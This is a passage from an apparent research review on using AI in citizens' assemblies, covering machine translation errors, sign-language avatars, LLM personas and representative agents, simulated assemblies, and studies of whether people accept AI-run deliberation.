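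Delays also add up. In the German sentence "Ich lehne den Vorschlag der Stadt ab" ("I reject the city's proposal"), the verb is "lehne ... ab", and its second part comes at the end. Translation software has to either guess the verb or wait for the rest of it and fall behind. If the software waits three seconds for the end of a phrase and then needs one second for each of the three steps, listeners are six seconds behind. If the translation also takes 10% longer to say than the original, they will be 12 seconds behind after a one-minute turn, and someone else may already be replying. Facilitators therefore need to pause before giving anyone the next turn.

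Newer systems use a single model to convert speech in one language directly into speech in another. This can reduce the delay and preserve some of the speaker's tone, which a written transcript loses. But unless the model also produces a transcript, nobody can tell whether it misheard a word or mistranslated it. Training such a model typically requires matching recordings in both languages, which are scarcer than translated texts. Speakers of less common languages may therefore be the last to benefit.

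Small translation errors can misrepresent a person's position. Suppose a French speaker says, "On peut, à la rigueur, accepter la taxe", meaning that they could accept the tax at a pinch. If the software drops "à la rigueur", the others hear "We can accept the tax", and the note-taker may record a reluctant participant as a supporter. Nobody asks about the sentence because it sounds normal. In Missions Publiques' *Multilingualism, a condition for keeping democracy alive*, Colin Scicluna, deputy head of the European Commission's interpretation service, warns that AI's mistakes are becoming more convincing.

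An overall accuracy score can hide this kind of error. Slides from CIOL (2026), a British professional body for linguists, include the NTR model, which evaluators developed for live subtitles:

accuracy = (words − translation errors − recognition errors) ÷ words

Evaluators weight the errors by severity, commonly counting a minor one as 0.25 and a critical one as 1. A 200-word contribution with four minor errors and one critical error would score 99%, above the 98% they usually consider acceptable, even if the critical error reversed what the speaker wanted.

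### What software did and what interpreters did

The European Union's assemblies are the best-known multilingual examples, though they relied less on software than descriptions of them can suggest. The Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021 and 2022, combined an online platform with panels of about 200 randomly selected citizens. The OECD credits eTranslation, the European Commission's machine translation service, with letting people contribute in all 24 official languages. It did so on the written platform, but professional interpreters translated speech in the panels.

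*Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2025) describes how the panels' facilitators typed each group's proposals into a spreadsheet, where Google Translate translated them into the group's four other languages. In one session, a Romanian facilitator heard French participants through an interpreter and wrote down their proposals in Romanian, which the software translated back into French. The word "égalité" (equality) came back as "émancipation". The interpreter, the facilitator or the software could have caused the change.

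The French speakers could notice this error because the result was in their own language. If the same word had been mistranslated only in a Hungarian column, they would probably never have known. The evidence comes from a single observer who followed five groups, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

Later panels have kept the same division of labour. The 2025 panel on the EU budget would have interpretation in 24 languages, according to the European Commission's *New European Budget Fit for Our Ambitions* (2025). Pope's *Do Multilingual Citizens’ Assemblies Work?* (2026) describes another panel from that year, in which 150 citizens discussed fairness between generations. Interpreters translated what people said. Each of the 12 small groups typically worked on a draft in English, which a machine instantly translated into four other main languages and interpreters conveyed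 in the rest. The public can also debate on the Commission's online platform, which offers "real-time translation" of written posts, according to the European Commission's *Closing Session of the European Citizens’ Panel on Tackling Hatred in Society*.

| Case | What software translated | What people translated |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the Future of Europe, online platform | Written contributions in 24 languages | Not reported |
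| Conference on the Future of Europe, panels | Draft proposals | Speech |
| EU panel on fairness between generations, 2025 | Drafts, from English into four main languages | Speech, and drafts in the other languages |
| Assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, 2026 | Transcripts, summaries and some remarks, using phone apps | Plenary sessions, and some conversations at the tables |
| Global Assembly on Food and Climate, 2026 | Not reported | Communication for each member, through a local host |
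| New York's participation platform | Website text and written contributions | Not reported |

In Esch, the facilitators first mixed languages at the tables, and members and facilitators translated for one another. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry (2026), in *Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country*, report that this slowed the conversation and made some people hesitant to speak. After the first session, the facilitators grouped people by language instead. Dembrane's software then translated the transcripts and summaries, so one facilitator who spoke no French could follow the French-speaking tables in English. The AI therefore mainly translated between tables, and people at the same table still needed a shared language or a human helper. One Turkish speaker, for example, joined the French-speaking groups with her husband interpreting.

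MacDonald-Nelson and Terry consider the technology a significant help to facilitators. They work for DemocracyNext, which helped design the assembly, and they don't report how accurate the translations were.

The 2026 Global Assembly on Food and Climate relied on people for translation. Its 105 members, from more than 60 countries and territories, met on video calls twice a week for seven weeks (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). Each had a community host who provided translation and practical support, according to the organisers' website, Global Assemblies. A host can fix a bad connection or explain an unfamiliar term. But the member depends heavily on one person, and other members can't easily tell whether the host has softened or shortened what the member said.

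In a simpler setting, New York City's Civic Engagement Commission uses Google's software to translate information and residents' contributions on its participation platform. The OECD presents this as a way to include immigrants and linguistic minorities without raising costs, but it doesn't report how many people used the translations or how good they were.

The European research project EUComMeet came closer to an assembly that depends on machine translation. In 2023, it brought together people from France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland online. More than 600 took part in at least one session, according to Democracy Technologies, and the project's platform had built-in translation. *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* describes EUComMeet's live interpretation as fully automatic. But Isernia (2025), in *The EUCOMMEET Project*, lists chat files for the European plenary and videos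 for the local and national discussions. The software therefore probably translated typed messages at the European level, which is much easier than interpreting speech.

### Languages with less support

Translation models learn largely from existing texts and their translations, which are plentiful for French and English but scarce for most of the world's 7,000 or so languages. The European Committee of the Regions tells users of eTranslation that quality can vary with the type of text and the pair of languages. Pope reports that machine translation is worse for less widely spoken languages, but gives no error rates. Heidi Rannik, an Estonian interpreter, told Pope about a recent machine translation that turned "foot and mouth disease" into "football and infantry".

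That mistake is harmless because it is absurd, but a plausible error does more damage. It causes speakers of a poorly supported language to misunderstand other participants and to be misunderstood by them. These speakers may then ask for more repetition, speak less or seem not to have followed the argument.

Translating through English makes this worse. With 24 languages there are 24 × 23 = 552 possible directions of translation. If everything goes through English, a system needs only 46, but an Estonian remark is then translated twice before a Maltese speaker hears it, and only once for an English speaker. Human interpreters have the same problem. Scicluna explains that few of them can work directly from Maltese into Finnish, so one interpreter translates into English or French and another translates that into Finnish.

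English also gains influence when the master draft is in English. One facilitator at the Conference on the Future of Europe said of the proposals that "if it's good in English, then it should be satisfactory". Participants who speak good English can then argue about the exact wording, which the others discuss in translation.

Translation quality could also differ along political lines. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) uses machine translation of European Parliament speeches to look for political bias in language models. Organisers could run a similar check by having the software translate contributions from opposing sides of the same question and asking bilingual readers whether one side loses more meaning.

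Organisers should also test each language separately before the assembly, because an average across languages would hide the worst cases. The tests should use recordings of ordinary people rather than prepared speeches. If the budget covers only a few interpreters, they should normally be assigned to the languages that the software handles worst among those members need. This may mean hiring a Tigrinya interpreter before a Spanish one, even if the assembly has more Spanish speakers.

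### Sign-language avatars

Brazil's federal participation platform, Brasil Participativo, has an animated figure that translates the website's text into sign language. The OECD says such tools can significantly improve the experience of people with hearing impairments. Many deaf people learn a sign language first and read the national language as a second language, so captions alone don't give them equal access.

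Deaf users have criticised signing avatars for stiff movements and inexpressive faces. These faults can affect meaning, because in many sign languages raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a question and a headshake can make it negative. An avatar that makes the right hand movements but omits the headshake could reverse a speaker's position. Sign languages also have their own grammar, so signing a Portuguese sentence word by word doesn't produce good Brazilian Sign Language.

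In 2018, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters warned against replacing human interpreters with avatars. They accepted avatars for fixed information prepared in advance, such as station announcements. Animation has improved since then, but an avatar that only turns text into signs still can't translate a deaf member's signing for the group. It can help the member read the briefing, but they need an interpreter to take part in the discussion.

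### Weighing inclusion against unequal quality

The case for machine translation is strongest where the alternative is a single working language. *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* cites a survey in which only 40% of Europeans believed they could hold a conversation in English. It also describes a woman from a rural area who took part in EUComMeet and thought the discussion would have been smoother in English, but admitted, when asked about her own English, that she couldn't have followed it. Organisers who only ask participants what they would prefer may miss this kind of exclusion, because people don't always realise that they would be excluded themselves.

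Cost is a weaker argument for AI translation in large assemblies. The EU spends about €1.5 million on each panel, and an official told Pope that interpretation costs no more than items such as members' travel and accommodation. Replacing the interpreters would therefore leave much of the bill unchanged. A town with a small budget, however, may not be able to afford any interpreters.

AI translation is fairly compared with the human interpreting that organisers can actually provide, which has weaknesses too. At the Conference on the Future of Europe, a 77-year-old Hungarian man was cut off when technical problems stopped him from hearing the interpretation. Interpreters' neutral voices also flattened speakers' anger and humour. Translators at the first Global Assembly, in 2021, often lacked time to convey nuance and personal stories, and some members got better translation than others.

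Even so, current evidence favours human interpreters for the live discussion. Scicluna says that AI can help when delegates read out prepared speeches, but has trouble when people speak spontaneously and jump between topics, as members of citizens' panels often do. The interpreters Pope spoke to think that AI is still far from replacing them, and one, Fernanda Vila Kalbermatten, adds that it can't tell what it means if someone is smiling or about to cry. All of them have a professional interest in this conclusion, and none offers measurements comparing AI with human interpreters. But Scicluna's point about spontaneous speech is consistent with how the software works, since speech recognition and translation both depend on knowing where a sentence ends. The EU could test the claim by running current software on recordings of past panels and having bilingual members score its output against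 the interpreters'.

Korybski, Davitti and colleagues (2022) tested a system that combines the two. A person repeats the speaker's words clearly into speech recognition software, and eTranslation turns the resulting text into translated captions. The person removes much of the noise before the speech reaches the software, and the transcript could supply captions in any number of languages. The system wouldn't help with a language that the translation model handles badly, but it would cost less than a full team of interpreters.

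People should also check any text that members will vote on. The European Commission's *Interpretation Disclaimer* treats only the original speech as an authentic record of a meeting. An assembly could adopt the same rule, keep the original words beside every translation, and let members correct how the draft presents their views. Bilingual readers would compare the final recommendations across languages before the vote. Without such a procedure, disputes about translation can take up time meant for the discussion. CORDIS's *Political participation in multilingual spaces* notes that multilingual deliberations tend to get stuck on whether the translation conveyed people's opinions correctly.

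Machine translation can do the most good with the least risk during breaks and meals. Interpreters at the Conference on the Future of Europe covered the formal sessions but not the coffee breaks and dinners, where people mostly stayed with others who spoke their language. A phone translation app is slow and sometimes wrong, but a mistake in casual conversation doesn't end up in the recommendations, and the speakers can try again.

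## Role-play, simulated voices and games

Some views may have nobody in the room to express them. Language models can supply these views in several ways, which replace people to very different degrees. A devil's advocate raises objections that the group has neglected. A persona speaks as a particular kind of person or interest, such as a night-shift worker or a river. An agent speaks for one real participant, who then doesn't have to attend. In a simulated assembly, models play all the members.

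| Use | What the model receives | What it produces | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The discussion so far | Objections or questions | The members, who can reject a weak point |
| Persona | The topic, the discussion and a description of someone absent | Comments and questions in the first person | People from the absent group, if organisers ask them |
| Agent for a participant | An interview with the participant, sometimes with stored notes | Arguments, and sometimes rankings, on that person's behalf | The participant |
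| Simulated assembly | A policy question and a set of personas | A transcript, with opinions or proposals | Experts, or researchers who compare it with a real assembly |

### Devil's advocates

Groups sometimes ask a member to argue against the prevailing view. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out that this person often doesn't believe the objections and may become unpopular for making them. They tested whether software could do the job in 24 chat groups of four people, each with three randomly assigned "seniors" in the majority and one "junior" in the minority.

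After every eight messages, the software challenged the majority's view, usually with a question. In a second version, the junior could also send the software private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. It kept posting its own objections too, so the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior.

The software's own objections improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. The private channel led juniors to contribute more, but they felt less satisfied and less safe about speaking up. One possible reason is that people find it easy to dismiss a machine's remarks, so juniors may have watched the others dismiss their opinions when the software voiced them.

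An earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), found only a slight, non-significant rise in how safe juniors felt. One junior was relieved that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but another participant ignored the AI more as the discussion went on.

Assembly members have no formal ranks, so they probably feel less pressure to conform than people in these groups. The results still suggest that a devil's advocate should raise its own objections and leave members to voice theirs. Chwalisz and colleagues favour a similar use, in which software points out that an emerging consensus hasn't dealt with a strong objection, and members then have to answer it themselves.

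### Personas for people who are absent

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested GPT-4o personas of absent people in a three-day assembly of 19 students on making their campus more sustainable. They used GPT-4o because students at an earlier assembly had struggled to play absent people convincingly. The 19 students had signed up rather than being chosen by lottery, and most already cared about the subject.

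For the first 30 minutes of the hour-long session, four small groups of students drafted questions for an expert panel while the tool transcribed their discussion. The model then used the transcript to invent three people whose views were missing, each with a job, an income, political leanings and a life story. Its instructions required at least one of them to have little interest in sustainability. When the students picked one of these people, the model wrote what that person disagreed with and what the discussion had left out. It could also suggest a question for the panel.

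Students agreed most strongly that the tool had sparked discussion of missing perspectives, with an average rating of 6.2, apparently out of 7. They rated its suggested questions lowest, at 5.4, because some were too general or repeated the students' own. Most didn't make the final list, but two groups adapted questions from personas of small business owners who worried about costs. One student said of such a persona, "It's not that Tony doesn't care about climate change at all", explaining that Tony couldn't afford to.

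After the assembly, students also reported more empathy for people with different views on sustainability. But they had spent the day in other discussions, and there was no control group, so the tool may not have caused the change. Fulay and Roy also didn't ask any local business owners or university staff whether the personas had represented them well.

Organisers could check this for most living groups, but not for future generations or a river. A model that speaks for people born in 2100 relies on assumptions about what they will value, and those people cannot object. Members can challenge the assumptions more easily if the persona lists them (for example, that people will still live in the valley and want to farm it).

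### How well personas match real opinions

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared 640 simulated Korean personas with national surveys on eight policy questions, each with two positions to choose from. Within demographic groups, the share choosing a position differed from the survey by 29 percentage points on average. For instance, all the personas preferred promoting flexible work to raising parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of survey respondents.

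The personas also failed to show which groups were more supportive. They matched the direction of the difference between two groups in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. The average gap fell from 41 points with no persona to 30 with a persona giving only age, sex, education and region, but a full biography didn't reduce it further (31 points).

The personas varied much less within demographic groups than real people did. When they answered the original questionnaires, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time. Two real people who matched on these traits did so only 4% to 8% of the time. An assembly that consults a simulated "retired woman from Busan" may therefore get an answer that seems typical but that few retired women there would give.

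Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, tried to restore variety by basing personas on the answers of real assembly members. For each of three topics, software sorted the members into five clusters and turned each cluster into a persona. The personas' survey answers were further apart than those of real members, with an average distance of 27.7 compared with about 18.8. This is partly due to the method, because five typical profiles will usually differ more than five randomly chosen people. But the two studies together show how personas can become stereotypes, with too little difference within groups and too much between them.

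More information about an individual may help, as Fulay and Roy cite research in which models predicted people's survey answers better when given much more personal detail. Jang and colleagues measured opinions rather than arguments, and a persona can raise a real concern about rents even if it is a poor guide to how many tenants share that concern.

### Agents that speak for participants

An agent can start from an interview with the person it represents. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 746 Americans. Participants helped to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities in three ways, in random order:

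- They joined a text discussion with four AI agents that played invented people.
- An agent interviewed them and then took their place in such a discussion.
- A single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget without any discussion.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. People rated the first two about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure matches the questionnaire participants filled in after each process. The same calculation gives 58% using participants' direct comparison of the three processes and about 40% using the ratings they gave along the way.

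None of the processes involved a discussion with other people, so the study can't show how using an agent compares with attending an assembly. When asked to imagine choosing between the two, participants were evenly split. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents for invented people to see what gave an agent influence. They measured how close the group's budget came to the one that each person wanted:

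similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities and the group gives each 25, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. Agents had more influence when they spoke later, ran on certain models, or had instructions to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferred numbers.

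In an assembly, this would reward people who know how to instruct an agent. In the study with real participants, those whose agents cooperated less were keener to be represented, so people may well choose stubborn agents if they can. Organisers could give every agent the same instructions and model, but then a participant with unusually strong views couldn't have a more forceful advocate.

Participants also need to notice when an agent misrepresents them. On the public platform *Habermolt*, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes and can join later discussions without asking. Users can edit the notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows them the action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Users therefore have to check the agent's work themselves, even though they joined because they were short of time.

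Opinions that agents wrote on their own from stored notes were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.75 versus 0.65). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. The comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions, but it suggests that stored notes are a poor substitute for asking someone about the topic. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

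Chwalisz and colleagues object that people who send an AI agent in their place get no practice in examining their own views or listening to others. But participants in the DeepMind study revised their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent represented them, compared with 15.4 when they took part themselves. People can evidently learn something without attending, at least over a short exercise.

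### Simulated assemblies

Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, had GPT-4o invent people with different interests in school mental health and write their discussion. They suggest two main uses. A trainee facilitator could interrupt a simulated discussion, see how the characters respond and try again. In an emergency such as a pandemic, an official could generate a simulated debate within minutes and ask the affected communities to comment on it.

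Rountree and Gastil want simulations to support human judgement, but they also suggest that local governments short of money could use simulations instead of an advisory mini-public. They leave others to test whether the simulations are realistic.

*KITA AI*, a 2026 paper by Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, describes a system for policymakers. Given a policy problem, a model suggests who is affected and what values they hold. Personas representing these people make proposals and object to one another's, and an objection that no persona answers counts as conceded. The system reports how each proposal looks under different value systems, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It doesn't force an agreement, so policymakers can see which conflicts remain. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that experts must interpret the results and that nobody should treat them as a public consultation.

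Jang and colleagues compared a simulation with a real deliberative poll, and their results support that warning. In the 2017 poll, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 agents using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents, and ran the simulation with six models.

| Stage | Real panel in favour of resuming | Simulated panels in favour of resuming |
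|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

The percentages exclude undecided people. Every simulation ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result. The real panel had three days with experts and moderators, while the agents had short summaries and three rounds of discussion. But a government would use a simulation to avoid that longer process.

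The agents' changes of mind also had little to do with what other agents said. In Jang and colleagues' other experiments, groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion whether the agents held a normal discussion or could each see only their own earlier remarks. The transcripts of the normal discussions still looked as though the agents were persuading one another.

Flechtner found a similar gap between how simulated discussions read and what they achieve in 1,980 runs, each with five AI agents, on 12 topics from real assemblies. The simulated discussions scored almost as well as human ones for qualities such as respect and giving reasons (2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98). But the agents started with only about a third of the variety of views of human groups.

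Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which checks whether people who share reasons also share policy preferences. For each pair, it takes the gap between how strongly their reasons correlate and how strongly their policy rankings do:

index = 1 − 2 × average gap

If every pair's reasons correlate at 0.7 and their rankings at 0.4, the gap is 0.3 and the index is 0.4. People can disagree about a policy and still score well, as long as their reasons differ to the same degree. The index rose by about 0.10 in human assemblies but only 0.03 in AI groups with detailed instructions. The more varied personas didn't improve it. Flechtner's models date from late 2025, but Jang and colleagues also found too little variety in newer ones.

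These weaknesses matter less for training facilitators, because the characters don't have to match a population. But they have to be difficult, and Flechtner reports that agents rarely defended incompatible positions. A trainee who practised only on them would be poorly prepared for an angry group. In an emergency, a simulated debate could give communities a list of concerns to correct, but officials shouldn't use it to estimate what those communities want.

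### Whether an imperfect voice is better than none

Even an accurate persona has no real experience behind it, as with invented testimony in a briefing. Nobody in the group it represents chose it to speak for them, and it faces no consequences for misleading the assembly. Organisers may also be tempted to report that members "heard from" night-shift workers when the words came from a model. One of Fulay and Roy's students feared that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting the people themselves.

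The best argument for personas is that, without them, the concerns of absent people often go unmentioned. Without the tool, the students might have sent the panel no questions about small businesses. A facilitator might have achieved the same benefit by asking which absent people would pay for each proposal. Fulay and Roy suggest comparing personas with ordinary role-play, which would show whether the AI adds anything.

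Organisers can get most of the benefit of personas by using them early, to find out whom they have forgotten to invite. Several of the students' personas were university maintenance staff, who worked on the same campus and could have spoken for themselves. If organisers invite the real people a model suggests, its errors do little harm because those people can correct them. Future generations and rivers cannot attend, but a named human advocate can at least explain the assumptions made on their behalf and take responsibility for them.

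### Gamification

The game-like features in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's gamification task could include points, a quiz or a town budget simulation. There seems to be no published trial of AI gamification in a mini-public, so its effect on deliberation is unknown.

Points are risky because software can count activity more easily than thought. If each comment earns one point, a member who makes ten quick comments outscores one who listens for an hour and changes their mind. Rewarding members for changing their minds would be no better, since they could pretend to.

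Games that make members face a trade-off are more promising. When Anthis and colleagues let agents write open-ended policies, the agents agreed immediately. They disagreed more when the researchers then gave them a fixed budget to divide. Assembly members could do the same exercise with real costs, and software could show what each choice would leave unfunded, without awarding points.

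## Whether trying AI, or being told about it, changes acceptance

Two of the best-known findings on AI in deliberation seem to conflict. Germans in the survey were less willing to join a discussion when they read that AI would do some of the work, but groups in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements 56% of the time.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch offer two explanations for the conflict. Their respondents only read about AI, while DeepMind's participants used it. Experiments also tend to leave out people who would refuse to take part. The results could also differ because DeepMind's participants compared texts while the German respondents judged a whole process, or because people may react differently if they know that AI wrote something. Organisers need to know which explanation is right, because a demonstration could win over people who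 have never tried the tools, but it can't reach people who don't attend.

### Reading about AI and using it

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience with AI might make people more supportive. Their data are only weak evidence for this, since frequent users of AI expected just as large a drop in quality as everyone else. But using a chatbot at work is different from having one summarise your argument, so these answers may not show how people would feel after trying AI in a deliberation.

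Trying a tool can also confirm people's doubts. In the Finnish trial, participants who had used automated moderation rated it less fair than others rated human moderators. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* reports a similar result from experiments in which Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi put people in ten-minute text chats with three or four others, and a bot raised a missing argument after two, five and eight minutes. In the larger experiment, with 2,611 people, groups with a bot acting as moderator mentioned 8% to 13% more arguments than groups without one. But their participants felt that the discussion represented people's views less well and gave them a less balanced chance to contribute, although the bot did not affect how evenly they contributed.

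Using AI therefore doesn't reliably improve people's opinion of it. The effect depends on how the tool changes the conversation, and a tool can achieve its purpose while making the discussion feel worse. A stronger test would ask the same people the same questions before and after they use a tool. The surveys from the Wuppertal chatbot trial may provide such a test.

### Who is left to give a rating

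Participants' ratings can look good just because sceptics didn't come. Suppose half the people invited are comfortable with AI and would rate a session 8 out of 10, while the other half are uneasy and would rate it 5. If everyone came, the average would be 6.5. If only 10% of the comfortable half and 5% of the uneasy half came, the average would be 7.0 without anyone having changed their mind.

DeepMind's virtual assembly could also have attracted people who were already relaxed about AI, because it matched the British population only on demographic traits. But self-selection can't explain the whole result, since such people have no obvious reason to prefer an AI's statement to a person's unless they find it better. The Finnish participants were volunteers too, and they preferred human moderators.

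### Liking a text and liking a process

People often like what AI writes. In an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 275 people compared an AI's summary of a medical consultation with a clinician's, and 71% said they would rather receive the AI's. The survey used only one pair of summaries, so a better-written clinician's summary might have reversed the result.

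People can prefer an AI-generated version of their opinion to the one they wrote themselves. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers composed a paragraph giving their view, then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. But as the title indicates, AI help can distort how readers see the writer, so readers may not understand the text as intended even when the writer approves of it.

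The German survey asked about joining a session, not about judging a text. Someone can refuse to attend a session run by AI and still think, without contradiction, that AI writes clearer summaries than a human note-taker. This difference explains much of the conflict between the findings without assuming that anyone changed their mind. Organisers therefore shouldn't treat a tool's success in text comparisons as evidence that people will accept an invitation to a session that uses it.

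### Knowing that AI did the work

The preference for the Habermas Machine's statements would be stronger evidence of acceptance if it held when people were told who or what wrote each statement. Experiments with labels suggest that it might. In the Australian survey, most of those who correctly guessed which summary came from AI still thought it captured the key issues better and was more empathetic. But they had not been told which summary was AI's, and people may be more likely to attribute a text to AI if they like it.

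Vuk and colleagues tested the effect of an AI label by randomly naming their bot "Alex (Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Moderator)". Compared with having no bot, the bot raised the number of arguments each person mentioned by 0.23 standard deviations without the AI label and by 0.15 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The label didn't cancel the benefit, but it may have reduced it. Participants' sense that the discussion represented everyone fell by almost the same amount with the label (0.19) as without it (0.185), so they seem to have disliked the interruptions more than the fact that an AI made them.

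*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label. The result in its title needs some caution because the AI label was flattering, describing the source as "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". An assembly member who reads "summarised by AI" gets no such assurance. A message can also persuade readers who disapprove of how it was produced.

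Labels may matter more when the AI seems to be a party with its own interests. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), people bargained in groups of three for ten rounds, each labelled as human or AI throughout. Being labelled as AI put people at a disadvantage. If this applies to assemblies, members may accept a note-taker labelled as AI more readily than an agent with the same label that argues for an absent participant.

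### The Turku experiment

An experiment at the University of Turku in Finland comes closest to testing these explanations in a real mini-public. In April 2026, students discussed how the university should regulate the use of AI in their studies. In the design that Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, some groups used AI to learn about the subject, some to combine their viewpoints, some for both and some for neither. This lets the researchers estimate the effect of each use, and whether the effect of using both differs from the sum of the two.

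In the deliberation described in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026), the university invited all 16,071 of its degree students. 680 volunteered and 470 took part, in 86 groups that met on Zoom for about two hours. Trained facilitators led the groups, whose members wrote questions for experts and then agreed on three recommendations. An AI agent built on the university's chatbot also answered questions, and a language model helped develop the recommendations.

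On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave an average rating of 9.0 for having enough opportunities to express their opinion and 8.4 for the fairness of the drafting. But these averages combine groups with and without AI, so they don't show whether AI raised or lowered the ratings. Kulha and colleagues leave that comparison for a later publication, and ECPR's *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Democratic Innovations* lists a paper on it for a conference session on 11 September 2026. In the University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study*, one student says that facilitation and the AI tool helped the group reach conclusions everyone could support, but one favourable quotation in a news item is very weak evidence.

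The comparison will show how people react to using AI, but not whether the prospect of using it deters them from taking part. The recruitment page, University of Turku's *Student Compass*, presented AI as the subject of the discussions and didn't mention it as a tool. This helps the experiment in one way, because students couldn't have stayed away to avoid the tool. But the subject probably attracted people interested in AI. Technology students made up 17% of the student body and 21% of the volunteers, compared with 17% and 10% for School of Economics students. Participants were also paid €80, which 89% of them gave as a reason for coming.

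The experiment may be too small to detect a penalty like the one in Germany. If half the 470 participants used AI for a given task, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 235) ≈ 0.26 standard deviations

The smallest detectable difference is larger still if people in the same group give similar ratings. The German penalty was 0.22 standard deviations for expected quality and 0.15 for interest. If the Turku researchers find no significant difference, a penalty of that size could still exist.

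### Accepting a decision one dislikes

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a result as legitimate even though they opposed it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase this willingness among 181 Americans recruited online.

About half of the 181 participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and their views on work. All participants later voted on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Before seeing the result, about half of each group explored a display that placed interviewees according to their predicted support for the proposal. They could click on a person to read parts of the interview and hear the person's voice. The researchers then told every participant that the decision had gone against them.

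Participants who had done the interview felt more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but didn't trust the outcome significantly more. The display had a larger effect on trust, though mostly among people who hadn't done the interview. The statistical model was

trust = baseline + a × interview + b × display + c × (interview × display) + controls

where "interview" and "display" are 1 for people who had them and 0 for everyone else. The estimates were b = 0.71 and c = −0.53. The display therefore raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations for people without an interview, but by only 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 for people with one. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more in the process and so resented losing more. With only 42 to 48 people in each of the four conditions, these estimates are rough.

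The display didn't change people's views on the policies, so they seem to have trusted the decision more without coming to agree with it. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose less, by 0.34, which was not quite significant at the 5% level.

However, the display increased trust in decisions that weren't real. The researchers had fixed the results in advance and chosen profiles to match them. An organiser could use a similar display to make a distorted result convincing.

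The study also can't show whether people would accept AI more readily than a human alternative, because everyone read that an AI model had generated the proposals and nobody had a human interviewer. In follow-up conversations with 22 participants, several said the AI was easier to talk to than a person who might judge them. Others feared that it would change their words, and one wanted to check its version against the transcript. The participants generally accepted AI for collecting and combining views but not for making the final decision.

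### Evidence from political campaigns

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, ran a related experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each person read that a campaign wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about and disagreed with the campaign on. The description randomly named either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and gave the aim as either to inform or to persuade.

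The table shows the average effect of naming a chatbot, on seven-point scales.

| Measure | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | No clear change | No clear change |
| How acceptable the contact is | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
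| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

The chatbot made people think worse of the contact and of the organisation behind it, but it didn't make them less willing to take part. If assemblies follow the same pattern, organisers could fill every seat and still lose trust, and attendance figures wouldn't show that loss.

It is unclear why willingness did not fall in the United States and the United Kingdom as it did in Germany. The margins of error in both countries rule out a drop as large as Germany's 0.30 points. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people were already so reluctant to talk to political opponents that AI could hardly make them more reluctant. But average willingness was 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in the United Kingdom, not much below the German average of 3.95, so it had room to fall.

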